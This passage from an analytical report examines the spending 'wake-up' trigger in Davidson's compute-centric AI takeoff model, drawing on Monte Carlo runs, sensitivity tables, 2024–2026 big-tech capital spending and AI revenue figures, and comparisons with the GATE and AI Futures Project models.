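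Rapid algorithmic progress by itself doesn't show that r is high. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and r were 1.07, research input would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year. Progress would slow when companies could no longer expand research that fast, so sustained growth in spending would matter a great deal.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test the same idea with current data. In the simplest case, with research fully automated, their condition amounts to r above 1. To apply it to AI that only assists researchers, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score built from many benchmarks. Progress sustains itself if one more point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate the increase at around 9%, based on engineers' reported speed-ups since the launch of coding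 agents. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the increase per point has been rising. The estimate suggests that, for now, AI progress still depends on growth in chips and people, which the trigger is supposed to speed up.

### Whether research runs short of computation

Automated researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think, and their work may be worth much less if they don't have enough. Davidson's full model reserves a fixed share of research tasks for physical computation, but the *Takeoff speeds report* says the simulation omits bottlenecks from computational experiments. The five-year takeoff may therefore be too fast.

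Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, a million AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments better. If it is near zero, extra researchers add almost nothing once all the chips are in use.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity for AI research with two models, which give opposite results. In the baseline model, computation and researchers are strong substitutes. The alternative model accounts for experiments that must grow with the largest training runs, and its estimated elasticity is about zero. Data on research computation and wages are limited, so the choice between the models depends mostly on how often useful research needs experiments near the frontier scale. Tadepalli's estimate of 49% leaves out this constraint, so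 it is probably too high if such experiments are essential.

Suppose algorithmic progress depends on frontier-scale experiments. If a company's computing power and its largest training run both grow fivefold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. The spending rush makes this worse. In the worked example, the largest run grows 0.3 orders of magnitude a year faster than the world's supply of chips, so a fixed share of chips can run about half as many frontier-scale experiments each year as the year before. Companies would have to give research a rapidly growing share of their chips to keep the number constant. The rush could therefore slow algorithmic progress for a few years, an effect that Davidson's model leaves out.

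The trigger has a larger effect if research needs computation but not at frontier scale. Davidson's rates imply that before the trigger, the world's computing power grows at 41% a year and algorithms improve at 25%. If the two rates keep the same proportion, algorithms improve at about 37% a year once computing power grows at 61%, instead of the 31% that human research alone would give. This doubles the trigger's boost to algorithms from 6 percentage points to 12, but raises the time saved per order of magnitude only from about 1.0 years to 1.1. The effect on takeoff is larger, because AI researchers who are short of chips can't shorten it as much, and the trigger keeps more of the influence it had when only spending varied.

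Historical evidence gives some support to the view that algorithmic progress depends on computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured progress came from larger training budgets, which grew about 4.1-fold a year, and not from the passage of time. Most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The evidence is partly extrapolated, and future improvements may not help more at larger scale.

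Spare chips shorten takeoff more if algorithms improve only when training runs grow. When algorithms improve on their own schedule, each order of magnitude of room left for scaling up when AI reaches 20% of tasks shortens takeoff by about 2.5 years. If algorithms improve only when training runs grow, the same room shortens takeoff by the time the world's computing power takes to grow tenfold, which is 3.8 years at 61% a year. Whether companies use up their spare chips before or during takeoff would then make about 50% more difference to its length.

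## What published runs of the model show

The full model recalculates research, automation and spending at every step, so its runs are a check on the simple calculations used so far. The published runs give a good idea of how uncertain the trigger's date is, but they show less about the trigger's effects, because most of them change several inputs at once and some move the trigger as a side effect.

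### Ten thousand runs

Epoch AI ran the model on 10,000 sets of inputs drawn from distributions that reflect Davidson's beliefs. The model's website reports the results under *Monte Carlo analysis*. The wake-up column in the table below gives the year the spending trigger fires.

| Percentile of runs | Wake-up | 20% of tasks | Full automation | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2026.6 | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 0.8 years |
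| 20th | 2028.7 | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 1.2 years |
| 50th | 2036.6 | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 years |
| 80th | 2055.3 | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 7.6 years |
| 90th | 2083.1 | 2088.2 | After 2100 | 12.5 years |

A tenth of the runs reach the trigger by the middle of 2026, half by 2036, and a tenth only after 2083. Most of that spread must come from inputs other than the trigger's setting, because moving the trigger from 1% of tasks to 20% in the worked example changed its date by only eight years.

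Each column ranks the runs separately, so a row does not describe a single run. The median dates for 20% of tasks and for full automation are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts only 2.9 years, because runs with late dates tend to have long takeoffs. Subtracting average dates is a safer way to estimate the intervals. On average, wake-up comes in 2044.6, automation of 20% of tasks in 2046.5 and full automation in 2051.5, so the trigger fires about two years before takeoff starts and about seven years before it ends. These intervals are approximate because some runs reach the trigger before 2100 but not full automation.

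The durations also leave out the 11% of runs that don't reach full automation by 2100. If all of those had long takeoffs, the median duration across all runs would be about 3.5 years.

Published medians differ because they come from different versions of the model.

| Run | Full automation | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|
| Single run with Davidson's best guesses | 2044 | 5 years |
| Single run with the website's default settings | About 2040 | 3.5 years |
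| Monte Carlo in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* | 2045 | 3.6 years |
| Monte Carlo in *Monte Carlo analysis* | 2043 | 2.9 years |

The "just 3 years" in Davidson's abstract matches the last row. He explains that random sampling cuts takeoff from five years to about four by lowering the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to about 3.3, since a large gap can't occur with a low requirement for full automation. Allowing for the chance that research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy cuts takeoff to three years. The 3.6 years in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* may come from a version without that last change, which would also explain its later arrival date. The 2040 date probably allows for AI that makes up for less training by running longer on each problem.

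Davidson keeps a median of three years for his own forecast but widens the simulated range, with a 10% chance of a takeoff under 0.3 years and a 10% chance of one over 20 years. He widens it to account for sudden advances that the model can't represent and for delays in training and deploying AI.

In the Monte Carlo runs, the median date for the spending trigger is 2036.6, and the median date for automating 20% of research tasks is 2036.7. The two dates are also within a year of each other at the 10th, 20th, 80th and 90th percentiles. So in a typical run, extra spending begins when AI can already do about a fifth of the research on chips and algorithms. Automated research overtakes rising human spending at a level of automation not much higher than this, so spending is the main source of extra speed for only a short time.

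The runs are therefore poor evidence of cause and effect. Runs with an early wake-up almost certainly also have an early arrival date, but this would be true even if the trigger had no effect, because a low requirement for full automation makes both dates earlier.

### How the trigger ranks against other inputs

The website's parameter importance analysis varies one input at a time, so it is closer to a test of the trigger itself. Epoch AI describes it as a "superficial sensitivity analysis". This report has no figure from that analysis for the trigger, so the ranking here is an estimate based on other runs and the earlier calculations.

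The predicted arrival date depends most on the effective compute needed for full automation. When Epoch repeated the Monte Carlo analysis with a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, the median arrival date moved from 2043 to 2034, or about two years earlier for each order of magnitude. The rate is similar in a single run of the default model, where lowering the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 moves arrival from 2040 to 2032.

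In the earlier calculations, moving the trigger from 20% to 1% brought arrival forward by two to three years, about as much as doubling software returns. Either change is equivalent to lowering the requirement for full automation by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, and Davidson's uncertainty about that requirement is far larger. The trigger is therefore a lower priority for research.

The gap matters most for takeoff duration. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimate the duration by dividing the gap by the speed of crossing it. In the aggressive case, a gap of 1 order of magnitude crossed at 2 orders of magnitude a year gives a takeoff of about half a year. The median case, 3.5 orders at 1.3 a year, gives about 3 years, and the conservative case, 8 orders at 0.5 a year, gives 16 years. Calculating the other combinations of gap and speed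 shows the effect of each input separately.

| Speed of crossing | Gap of 1 order | Gap of 3.5 orders | Gap of 8 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders a year | 0.5 years | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 1.3 orders a year | 0.8 years | 2.7 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.5 orders a year | 2.0 years | 7.0 years | 16.0 years |

At the median speed, changing the gap moves takeoff duration from under one year to more than six. Moving the trigger from 1% to 20% changed the duration by only one or two years. The trigger affects takeoff duration by changing how fast the gap is crossed, as does everything else that speeds up AI progress.

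The slides also suggest that spending may grow no faster after waking up than it did in the 2010s, when it added about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year to the largest training runs. They list recognition by investors as a reason for spending to grow faster, and limits on budgets and chip supply as reasons for it to grow more slowly. Their estimate for takeoff is 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, which is still faster than the growth the model assumes before the trigger.

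### How other inputs move the trigger

Changing the gap or the requirement for full automation also moves the trigger, even if the trigger's setting stays the same. Those two inputs determine the compute needed to automate 20% and 100% of tasks, and the trigger's position depends on both. The *Takeoff speeds report* says that the model uses "a pretty hacky method" to set the compute needed for other percentages.

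The method divides the gap between automating 20% of tasks and full automation into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. Automating 50% of tasks needs four steps less than full automation, 20% needs seven less, 10% needs 8.5 less, 5% needs 9.5 less and the first task needs 10.5 less. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, each step is 0.57 orders of magnitude.

A straight line between the 5% and 10% points puts 6% at 9.3 steps below full automation, or 9.3/7 = 1.33 times the gap. Writing R for the requirement for full automation and G for the gap, both in orders of magnitude, the trigger fires at

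R − 1.33G

With Davidson's best guesses, this is 36 − 5.3 = 30.7, or about 5e30 FLOP. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude above the bottom of the curve, within the range of half to one order assumed so far, and 1.3 orders below the 20% mark. Davidson estimates growth of 0.7 orders a year straight after the trigger, so covering those 1.3 orders takes 1.9 years, which matches the average interval in the Monte Carlo runs.

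The next table shows where the 6% trigger lands as the two inputs change.

| Compute for full automation | Gap | Compute for 20% of tasks | Compute at the 6% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 10,000 | 1e32 | 5e30 |
| 1e38 | 10,000 | 1e34 | 5e32 |
| 1e39 | 10 million | 1e32 | 5e29 |
| 1e36 | 100 | 1e34 | 2e33 |

Raising only the requirement also raises the trigger by the same factor. This makes sense if all cognitive work is harder to automate than people thought.

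The third row describes someone who still thinks 20% of tasks need 1e32 FLOP but now thinks the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more than before. They might have decided, for example, that language models can handle the easy fifth of cognitive work but that the rest requires compute-intensive training by trial and error. Their estimate for the easy tasks has not changed, yet the trigger falls tenfold. When the model runs with these inputs, investors' wake-up comes about 2.5 years earlier.

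This happens because R and G in the formula rise together when the 20% mark is held fixed, and each order of magnitude they rise lowers the trigger by a third of an order of magnitude. Wake-up can come earlier even if the requirement for 20% of tasks also rises, as long as it rises by less than about a quarter as many orders of magnitude as the requirement for 100%.

Davidson's curve makes some sense if the gap is wide because AI is much better at some tasks than others, since the easy tasks are then probably spread out as well. But evidence about the hardest tasks alone gives no reason to expect the early tasks to be easier. The curve treats both kinds of evidence the same way, and the spending trigger is in the part of the curve that Davidson had the least evidence about.

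### A curve that leaves the trigger in place

The code can easily be changed so that the compute requirements for easy tasks depend only on the requirement for 20% of tasks. In one altered version, 10% of tasks always needs 14% as much compute as 20% of tasks, 5% needs 3.7% as much, and the first task needs 1%. These fractions reproduce Davidson's curve at his best guesses. In this version, raising the requirement for the hardest tasks doesn't change when wake-up happens.

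Comparing the two versions shows what moving the trigger does in the full model. Suppose AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 1e32 FLOP, as in Davidson's best guess, but one algorithmic trick is then enough to reach 100%. Full automation also needs 1e32 FLOP, so the gap is 1 (no extra compute).

| | Davidson's curve | Altered curve |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the 6% trigger | 1e32 | 5e30 |
| Wake-up, compared with best guess | 3 years later | No change |
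| Full automation, compared with best guess | Just over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| Takeoff duration | Just over 9 months | About 1 month longer |

In both columns, automating 20% of tasks and full automation each require 1e32 FLOP. The columns differ mainly in the compute at which the trigger fires. Firing it three years earlier brings full automation forward by a little over two years and hardly changes the length of takeoff.

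That is a large effect compared with the earlier estimate that moving the trigger by one year shifts arrival by 0.28 to 0.375 years. The effect is large because training runs are still scaling up at arrival. With growth of 0.29 orders of magnitude a year before the trigger and 0.7 during the scale-up, moving the trigger three years earlier should bring arrival forward by 3 × (1 − 0.29/0.7), or about 1.8 years. The shift in the runs is slightly larger, probably because the altered curve also lets AI take over some easy research tasks earlier.

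So the simple calculations come close to the full model's result in this extreme case. They would presumably be about as accurate with a wider gap, where they give a smaller effect.

### Why a smaller gap delays full automation

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of Davidson's report complains that the model keeps predicting a later AGI arrival when the gap is smaller, which confuses readers. Readers expect the opposite because a smaller gap sounds like faster progress.

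The result depends on holding the requirement for full automation fixed. If full automation needs 1e36 FLOP, shrinking the gap from 10,000-fold to 100-fold raises the requirement for automating 20% of tasks from 1e32 to 1e34 FLOP, so AI needs more compute before it is of much use. The *Takeoff speeds report* attributes the result to earlier systems doing less to accelerate AI development.

The trigger adds to this delay. Shrinking the gap by two orders of magnitude raises the trigger by 2.7 orders of magnitude, so spending stays at its slow rate for longer. By the earlier formula, each order of magnitude adds 1 to 1.5 years, so the delay from spending alone is 2.5 to 4 years. A user can't cancel this delay by lowering the trigger's setting, because with a gap of 100 even the first task needs 1e33 FLOP, 200 times what the trigger needed before.

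Davidson concludes from runs like this that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival. This is correct for the model, but people should hesitate to apply it to the world, because it holds only when whatever widens the gap leaves the other inputs unchanged. A slow takeoff might happen because companies find it hard to use AI for part of a job, or because good training data for harder tasks runs out. Either problem could also reduce investment and make AI less useful to researchers, and then a slow takeoff would come with a late arrival.

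The reviewer also thinks the gap is probably larger than Davidson's estimate. Davidson averages several lines of evidence, but the reviewer argues that some of them give only a minimum, so the largest minimum should count for more than the average. For example, the gap within language tasks may be more than four orders of magnitude, and learning by trial and error may add another four or more. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, each extra order of magnitude in the gap lowers the trigger by 1.33 orders. A gap of six orders would put the trigger near 1e28, hundreds of times lower than Davidson's best guess.

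### Runs with much earlier and later dates

Inputs well within the range of informed opinion can move the whole forecast into the 2020s. One much-discussed combination sets the requirement for full automation at 3e29 FLOP, the gap at 100 and software returns at 2.5. With those inputs, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway growth begins in mid-2028.

That is about 12 years earlier than the default date of 2040. The requirement is 6.5 orders of magnitude lower, which at two years per order would account for the whole change. The other two inputs roughly cancel out, since higher software returns make arrival earlier and a smaller gap makes it later.

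The trigger is still set at 6%, but it now fires at about 7e26 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude lower than before. The gap had to be reduced to keep the run sensible. With a gap of 10,000, the trigger would have fired at about 1.5e24 FLOP, less than Google used to train PaLM, so investors would have started increasing their spending by 2022.

The 12-year change shows that the trigger's setting alone is of little use for predicting when it fires. Two people who both accept 6% can disagree by a decade about the date because they disagree about how much compute it takes to reach 6%.

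Other changes push the dates later. Increasing the penalty for duplicated research effort can move full automation from 2040 to 2045. This five-year delay is larger than the shift from moving the trigger across its whole range, but it may be partly an artefact of changing only one input.

As with duplicated work in hardware research, a higher penalty should come with a higher r, the returns to research, so that the model still matches the historical record. The higher penalty then only lengthens the lag before extra research pays off. If the run that gives 2045 left r unchanged, it assumed a research process too wasteful to have produced the progress in that record.

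Some reasons to expect later dates don't correspond to any of the model's inputs. Publishers might withhold their work from training, or machine-written text might lower the quality of the available data. AI might also keep struggling with unfamiliar situations however much compute companies use. And if companies adopt AI because it is cheaper than their staff, even though its work is worse, automating 6% of tasks will add less to the economy than the task weights imply.

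These problems could reverse the spending growth that the trigger starts. In the model, spending keeps growing quickly once AI can do 6% of tasks. In reality, AI might automate 10% of tasks and then stall for several years, and disappointed investors might cut their budgets. No setting of the trigger produces that path, so the runs leave out one of the more plausible ways for an early wake-up to end badly for investors and delay full automation.

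### What changing one input at a time misses

The reviewer asked Davidson for a different kind of sensitivity analysis, because changing one input while the rest stay at their defaults doesn't show whether its effect would be much larger or smaller at other values of those inputs. The reviewer suggested averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, testing inputs in pairs, and calculating how strongly each input correlates with the results across the Monte Carlo runs.

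Testing one input at a time can understate the combined effect of changing both. In the slides' median case, takeoff lasts 2.7 years. The conservative gap alone adds 3.5 years and the conservative speed alone adds 4.3, which sum to 7.8, but changing both together adds 13.3.

The effects of changes to the model can also overlap. Training compute and algorithms together grow about 2.5 times a year in the default model, but Epoch has measured about 12 times a year since 2023. Using the faster rate moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering only the requirement, to 2e32, moves it to 2032. The two changes save about 5 and 8 years separately but only about 11 together, because faster growth saves less time when the requirement is lower. The trigger's effect also shrinks when growth is faster. It is several times as large at Davidson's default growth rates, which a one-at-a-time test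 would use, as at recent rates.

The model leaves out some interactions. For example, it assumes a better algorithm gives the same multiplier on small and large training runs, but the reviewer cites measurements showing that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. By that estimate, giving a transformer ten times more compute is equivalent to giving an LSTM about 15 times more. If future improvements work the same way, spending and algorithms reinforce each other, and the room for scale-up matters more than the model assumes.

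The most important link the model leaves out for the trigger is the one to the spending growth that follows. The model sets the two separately, so a test that moves the trigger from 20% to 1% assumes that investors who react early respond as strongly as those who react late. There are good reasons to think early investors could respond either less or more strongly. Investors who react when AI can do only 1% of tasks have less revenue to reinvest and less proof that AI is worth the money, so they may raise spending more cautiously. But reacting early could also be a sign that investors are generally keen on AI and will spend heavily throughout.

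The next table uses the worked example to show how much this matters. Growth after the scale-up is either 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for both triggers, as before, or 0.35 for one and 0.5 for the other. The growing share of chips adds 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, up to a total of 0.86. Times are in years from when AI can automate 1% of tasks.

| Response of investors | Arrival, trigger at 1% | Arrival, trigger at 20% | Years saved by the earlier trigger |
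|---|---|---|---|
| Same strength either way | 12.9 | 15.9 | 3.0 |
| Stronger if they wake up late | 14.7 | 14.3 | −0.4 |
| Stronger if they wake up early | 10.3 | 17.0 | 6.7 |

The trigger makes almost no difference to the arrival date if late investors respond more strongly, but more than twice as much difference as the standard test suggests if early investors do. When early and late investors respond equally, takeoff lasts 10.0 years with a trigger at 1% and 7.9 years with a trigger at 20%. A stronger late response changes these to 11.4 and 6.3 years. With a stronger early response, the 1% trigger gives the shorter takeoff, at 7.8 years compared with 9.0 years for the 20% trigger.

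Drawing all the inputs at random doesn't solve this unless the draws link the trigger to the growth after it. Davidson's sampling rules out some impossible combinations, such as a large gap with a low requirement for full automation. A more useful test of the trigger would rerun the same 10,000 sets of inputs with the trigger at 1%, 6% and 20%, keep the compute for each share of tasks fixed, and repeat this with weaker and stronger investor responses.

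## Spending before automation: recent data and models without a trigger

In Davidson's model, heavy spending on AI starts after AI becomes useful. At the default settings of Epoch's code, AI can automate 1% of cognitive tasks in about 2029 and 20% in about 2036, so the spending trigger, set at 6%, is reached around 2034 or 2035. But four technology companies nearly tripled their capital spending between 2024 and 2026, when AI was probably doing no more than 1% or 2% of cognitive work.

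### What the largest companies spent

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft publish their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) every quarter. Most of it now goes to chips and data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined total at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. That is also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026.

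*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts total capex for 2025 at about $410 billion. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Rise on the year before | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
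| 2024 | $250 billion | | |
| 2025 | $410 billion | 64% | 49% |
| 2026, planned | $730 billion | 78% | 58% |
| 2027, upper estimate | $1,163 billion | 59% | 47% |

The bank may have counted more than these four companies, so the last row probably overstates the growth.

Growth of 58% is far above the model's 22% after the trigger, but the 22% covers all the world's chips. Davidson also expected spending on the largest training run to grow 75% a year before 2030 without any trigger, so fast growth in AI budgets doesn't prove that the trigger has fired.

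The amount of money is harder to reconcile with the model. When Davidson wrote, the market for AI chips was about $20 billion a year, and the *Takeoff speeds report* mentions extrapolations in which it grows to $300 billion by 2030. The four companies will pass that in 2026 if 41% of their capital spending goes on AI chips, which seems likely. Davidson expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion, which is about as much as the four companies now put into capital spending every two days.

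The effect on the world's total chip spending is less clear. If half of the $320 billion increase between 2025 and 2026 paid for chips, that would be $160 billion of extra demand. The semiconductor industry took in about $550 billion when Davidson wrote, and at annual growth of 6% to 20% it would have reached between $660 billion and $1 trillion by 2025. Four buyers would then have added 16% to 24% to the industry's revenue in one year, although part of that would be higher prices. The model's growth rates of 20% before the trigger and 22% after it correspond to annual rises of 22% and 25%, a difference much too small to see in data this rough.

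### How much work AI already does

Davidson estimates that automating 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to accounts it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026). Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion at an annual rate, which corresponds to automating 0.09% of tasks by Davidson's estimate. If all AI developers together sell three times as much as Anthropic, the figure is about 0.3%.

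Anthropic's slightly different estimate barely changes the answer. Its filing values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), so 1% is worth about $400 billion.

Revenue understates what AI could readily do because customers pay much less for AI than for the people it could replace. Davidson estimated that enough chips to match a human brain would rent for about $10 an hour. If competition pushed the price of AI work down to that level, and the same work cost $40 an hour in wages, AI companies would earn a quarter of the wages they replaced. Industry revenue of $139 billion would then represent $555 billion of work, or 1.1% of tasks.

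Revenue also leaves out work that organisations could hand to AI within a year but haven't, although the trigger counts this work. Conversely, some revenue comes from tasks that nobody did before, or from people who use AI as an assistant but work as many hours as ever.

The best direct estimate is that 1.4% of all work was done with AI in mid-2026. It comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. They use records of how people use Claude at work, and count a task as affected by AI if people use Claude for it significantly, with assistive use counting for half. On this measure, AI affects 14% of American work. They also estimate, from a government survey of firms, that AI has spread to about 10% of the places where it could do those tasks. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.4%.

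Their scenarios assume that AI automates 50% to 90% of this work and assists with the rest. Nearly all the affected work is in cognitive occupations, which make up 62.4% of American employment. The automated share of cognitive work is therefore between 1.1% (0.014 × 0.5/0.624) and 2.0% (0.014 × 0.9/0.624).

That is still a measure of use. Removing the 10% for adoption gives a rough ceiling on what AI could do if every firm used it.

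| Method | Share of cognitive tasks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, at $500 billion for 1% | 0.09% |
| Three times that revenue, for the whole industry | 0.3% |
| The same, if AI costs a quarter of the pay it replaces | 1.1% |
| American work that AI automates | 1.1% to 2.0% |
| The same, if every firm adopted AI | 11% to 20% |

The figure in the last row is too high for Davidson's definition, because people can use AI significantly for a kind of task while it fails at many individual cases, and the world probably doesn't have enough chips to replace everyone who does such work. But the figure is far enough above 6% to leave doubt about whether AI has reached the trigger. The claim that companies started spending far below 6% is based on how much people use AI, whereas the trigger depends on what AI could readily do.

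### If the trigger has already fired

If the surge since 2024 is the faster growth that the trigger is supposed to start, it began about ten years earlier than the default run predicts. Two mistakes could explain the gap, and they lead to very different forecasts.

Davidson may have overestimated how much automation investors need to see before they spend more. Lowering the trigger's threshold doesn't fix this, because even a 1% trigger fires only in about 2029, so a user would have to set the date by hand. Moving the trigger one year earlier brings full automation forward by roughly 0.28 to 0.375 years, so moving it ten years earlier would shift full automation from 2040 to 2036 or 2037. Takeoff would last up to a year longer than with a 6% trigger, because the spending rush would end before takeoff began.

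Alternatively, investors may have reacted when AI could automate around 6% of tasks, as Davidson guessed, because AI reached that level much sooner than he expected. In that case, full automation probably requires far less than 1e36 FLOP, since the model derives the compute for easy tasks from the compute for hard ones. At the tenth percentile of Epoch's runs, the trigger fires by mid-2026 and full automation comes in 2029, two years after AI can automate 20% of tasks.

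The same spending figures therefore fit an arrival date of about 2030 or about 2037. Better measurements of what AI can do could show which date is right, but better spending data can't.

### If the trigger has yet to fire

The limited spread of AI is the strongest evidence that the real switch is still to come. Davidson's wake-up involves governments and militaries as well as technology companies, whereas the firms now spending most heavily were already in the computing business. If a 6% trigger depended on actual use, it would fire when the automated share of cognitive work passed 6%. On the paths that Korinek and colleagues set out, that happens in mid-2027 in the extreme scenario and mid-2028 in the middle one. In the modest scenario, the share is still about 3% in 2030. They assign no probabilities to the three scenarios.

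But the trigger would then slow the growth of AI spending instead of speeding it up, unless the rest of the chip market is shrinking quickly. The four companies' budgets are growing at 58% a year, while chip spending in the model grows at 22% after the trigger. A user who believes the trigger is still to come has to raise the model's growth rates before the trigger, after it, or both.

The model also limits spending growth by capping world spending on chips at 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year when Davidson wrote. The four companies' 2026 budgets total about 7% of that cap. They would reach it on their own in four and a half years at their current growth rate, or in twelve years at 22% growth.

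On this view, full automation comes earlier than the default date, mostly because background growth is fast. The trigger would matter little, since at the recent pace moving it from 20% of tasks to 1% brings the date forward by only about five months. Takeoff would be about 2.5 years longer than the model predicts for each order of magnitude of possible scale-up that companies use before AI reaches 20% automation.

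### If investors are paying for future automation

Investors may be spending based on what they expect AI to do. Davidson expected impressive demonstrations to trigger the wake-up, but his model can represent them only through the share of tasks AI can already automate.

If equipment lasts four years and companies want a 10% annual return, every $100 they spend must bring in about $32 a year. If they spend $730 billion every year, the four years' worth of equipment in use at any time must earn about $920 billion a year. To justify that spending, AI would have to automate roughly 1.8% of cognitive tasks, measured by pay, if AI companies keep all the value, or 7.4% if they keep a quarter. Buildings last longer than four years and not all of the spending is for AI, which lowers these figures, but electricity and staff costs raise them.

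6% may be a reasonable guess at the share that justifies heavy spending, if it refers to the share investors expect within a few years.

Anthropic's finances show the same pattern. Some investors value the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), or 32 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. Its contracts for computing power total roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), or about 14 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic plans to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees, more than its annualized second-quarter revenue.

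These sums make sense only if revenue keeps growing very quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in 2025. Another year of such growth would take it from $46 billion a year to more than Davidson's $500 billion, but the company warns that its growth may not be sustainable.

Expectations can also fall quickly. The four large companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had all spent more cash than they brought in. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' capital spending was $497 billion, almost all of the $498 billion that their operations generated, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).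 A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over.

From here, faster growth depends on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds, so spending based on expectations works like an early trigger that might switch off again. In the worked example, a three-year slump that cut growth from 0.4 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year would lose 0.45 orders of magnitude and delay full automation by about 1.1 years. The slump would lengthen takeoff by the same amount if it came after AI reached 20% of tasks, but wouldn't change takeoff's length if it came before.

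This explanation fits the evidence better than the other two. It accounts for heavy spending alongside limited use, and for share prices that move with news about future profits. It doesn't rule out that AI can already do 6% of tasks.

### Spending chosen by looking ahead

Epoch's *GATE* has no spending trigger. It replaces Davidson's fixed growth rates with an imaginary planner who runs the whole economy and decides each year how much to consume and invest. The planner can invest in chips, factories and data centres, in research on hardware and software, or in ordinary capital. The planner maximises the total value of consumption, giving future consumption less weight than present consumption. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute will automate how many tasks, so investment rises before automation does.

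How far ahead of automation the planner spends depends on what it buys. Suppose an asset loses a fraction δ of its value each year, the interest rate is r, and AI will make the asset more profitable in T years. The extra profit is then worth e^(−(r + δ)T) times as much to today's buyer as it would be if it started immediately. The next table assumes an interest rate of 10% and annual losses in value of 35% for chips and 5% for buildings and power lines. These figures are illustrative and don't come from GATE.

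| Extra profit starts in | Value kept, chips | Value kept, buildings and power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 74% |
| 5 years | 11% | 47% |
| 10 years | 1% | 22% |

Someone who expects widespread automation in ten years has good reason to build power lines now but almost no reason to buy chips. Companies buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips in 2026 must either expect them to pay off by about 2029 or want them for use today.

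The adjustment costs in GATE also change when the planner builds. If the extra cost rises with the square of the amount built in a year, building ten data centres in one year adds 100 units, five a year for two years adds 50, and two a year for five years adds 20. A planner who knows that automation is coming will therefore start early and spread out the work. As a result, adjustment costs cause less delay than they would for investors who wait for proof and then have to build everything in a hurry.

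Two optional parts of the model delay automation. In one, investors are unsure how much compute automation needs and revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation compared with the basic version. In the other, the planner ignores some of the benefits that research brings to everyone else, and so spends too little on it.

If uncertainty and frictions cut average growth in effective compute from 0.4 to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, the six orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and full automation would take 17.1 years instead of 15. That two-year delay is about as large as the effect of moving Davidson's trigger from 1% to 20%.

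GATE is better than a model with a spending trigger at describing why companies spend before AI has automated much, but its planner is too rational to represent 2026 well. Real companies collect only part of the value they create, compete with each other, and have shareholders who can panic. Epoch chose a planner partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work, but this choice leaves out the rivalry that may be driving some of the spending.

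### Compute growth as an input

Another approach is to leave out the reasons companies spend. In the model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the user sets how fast compute grows, and the model includes no investor response to automation.

*From AGI to ASI* gives yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, which can be used to estimate how spending affects dates in a model like this. The next table varies only the growth in investment and shows the time needed to cross the gap of four orders of magnitude between automating 20% of tasks and full automation. It leaves out automated research, which the AI Futures Project includes, so the project's own dates would differ.

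| Yearly growth in investment | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to gain four orders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.35 | 3.0 |
| 2.5 times | 1.05 | 3.8 |
| 1.25 times | 0.75 | 5.3 |
| None | 0.65 | 6.1 |

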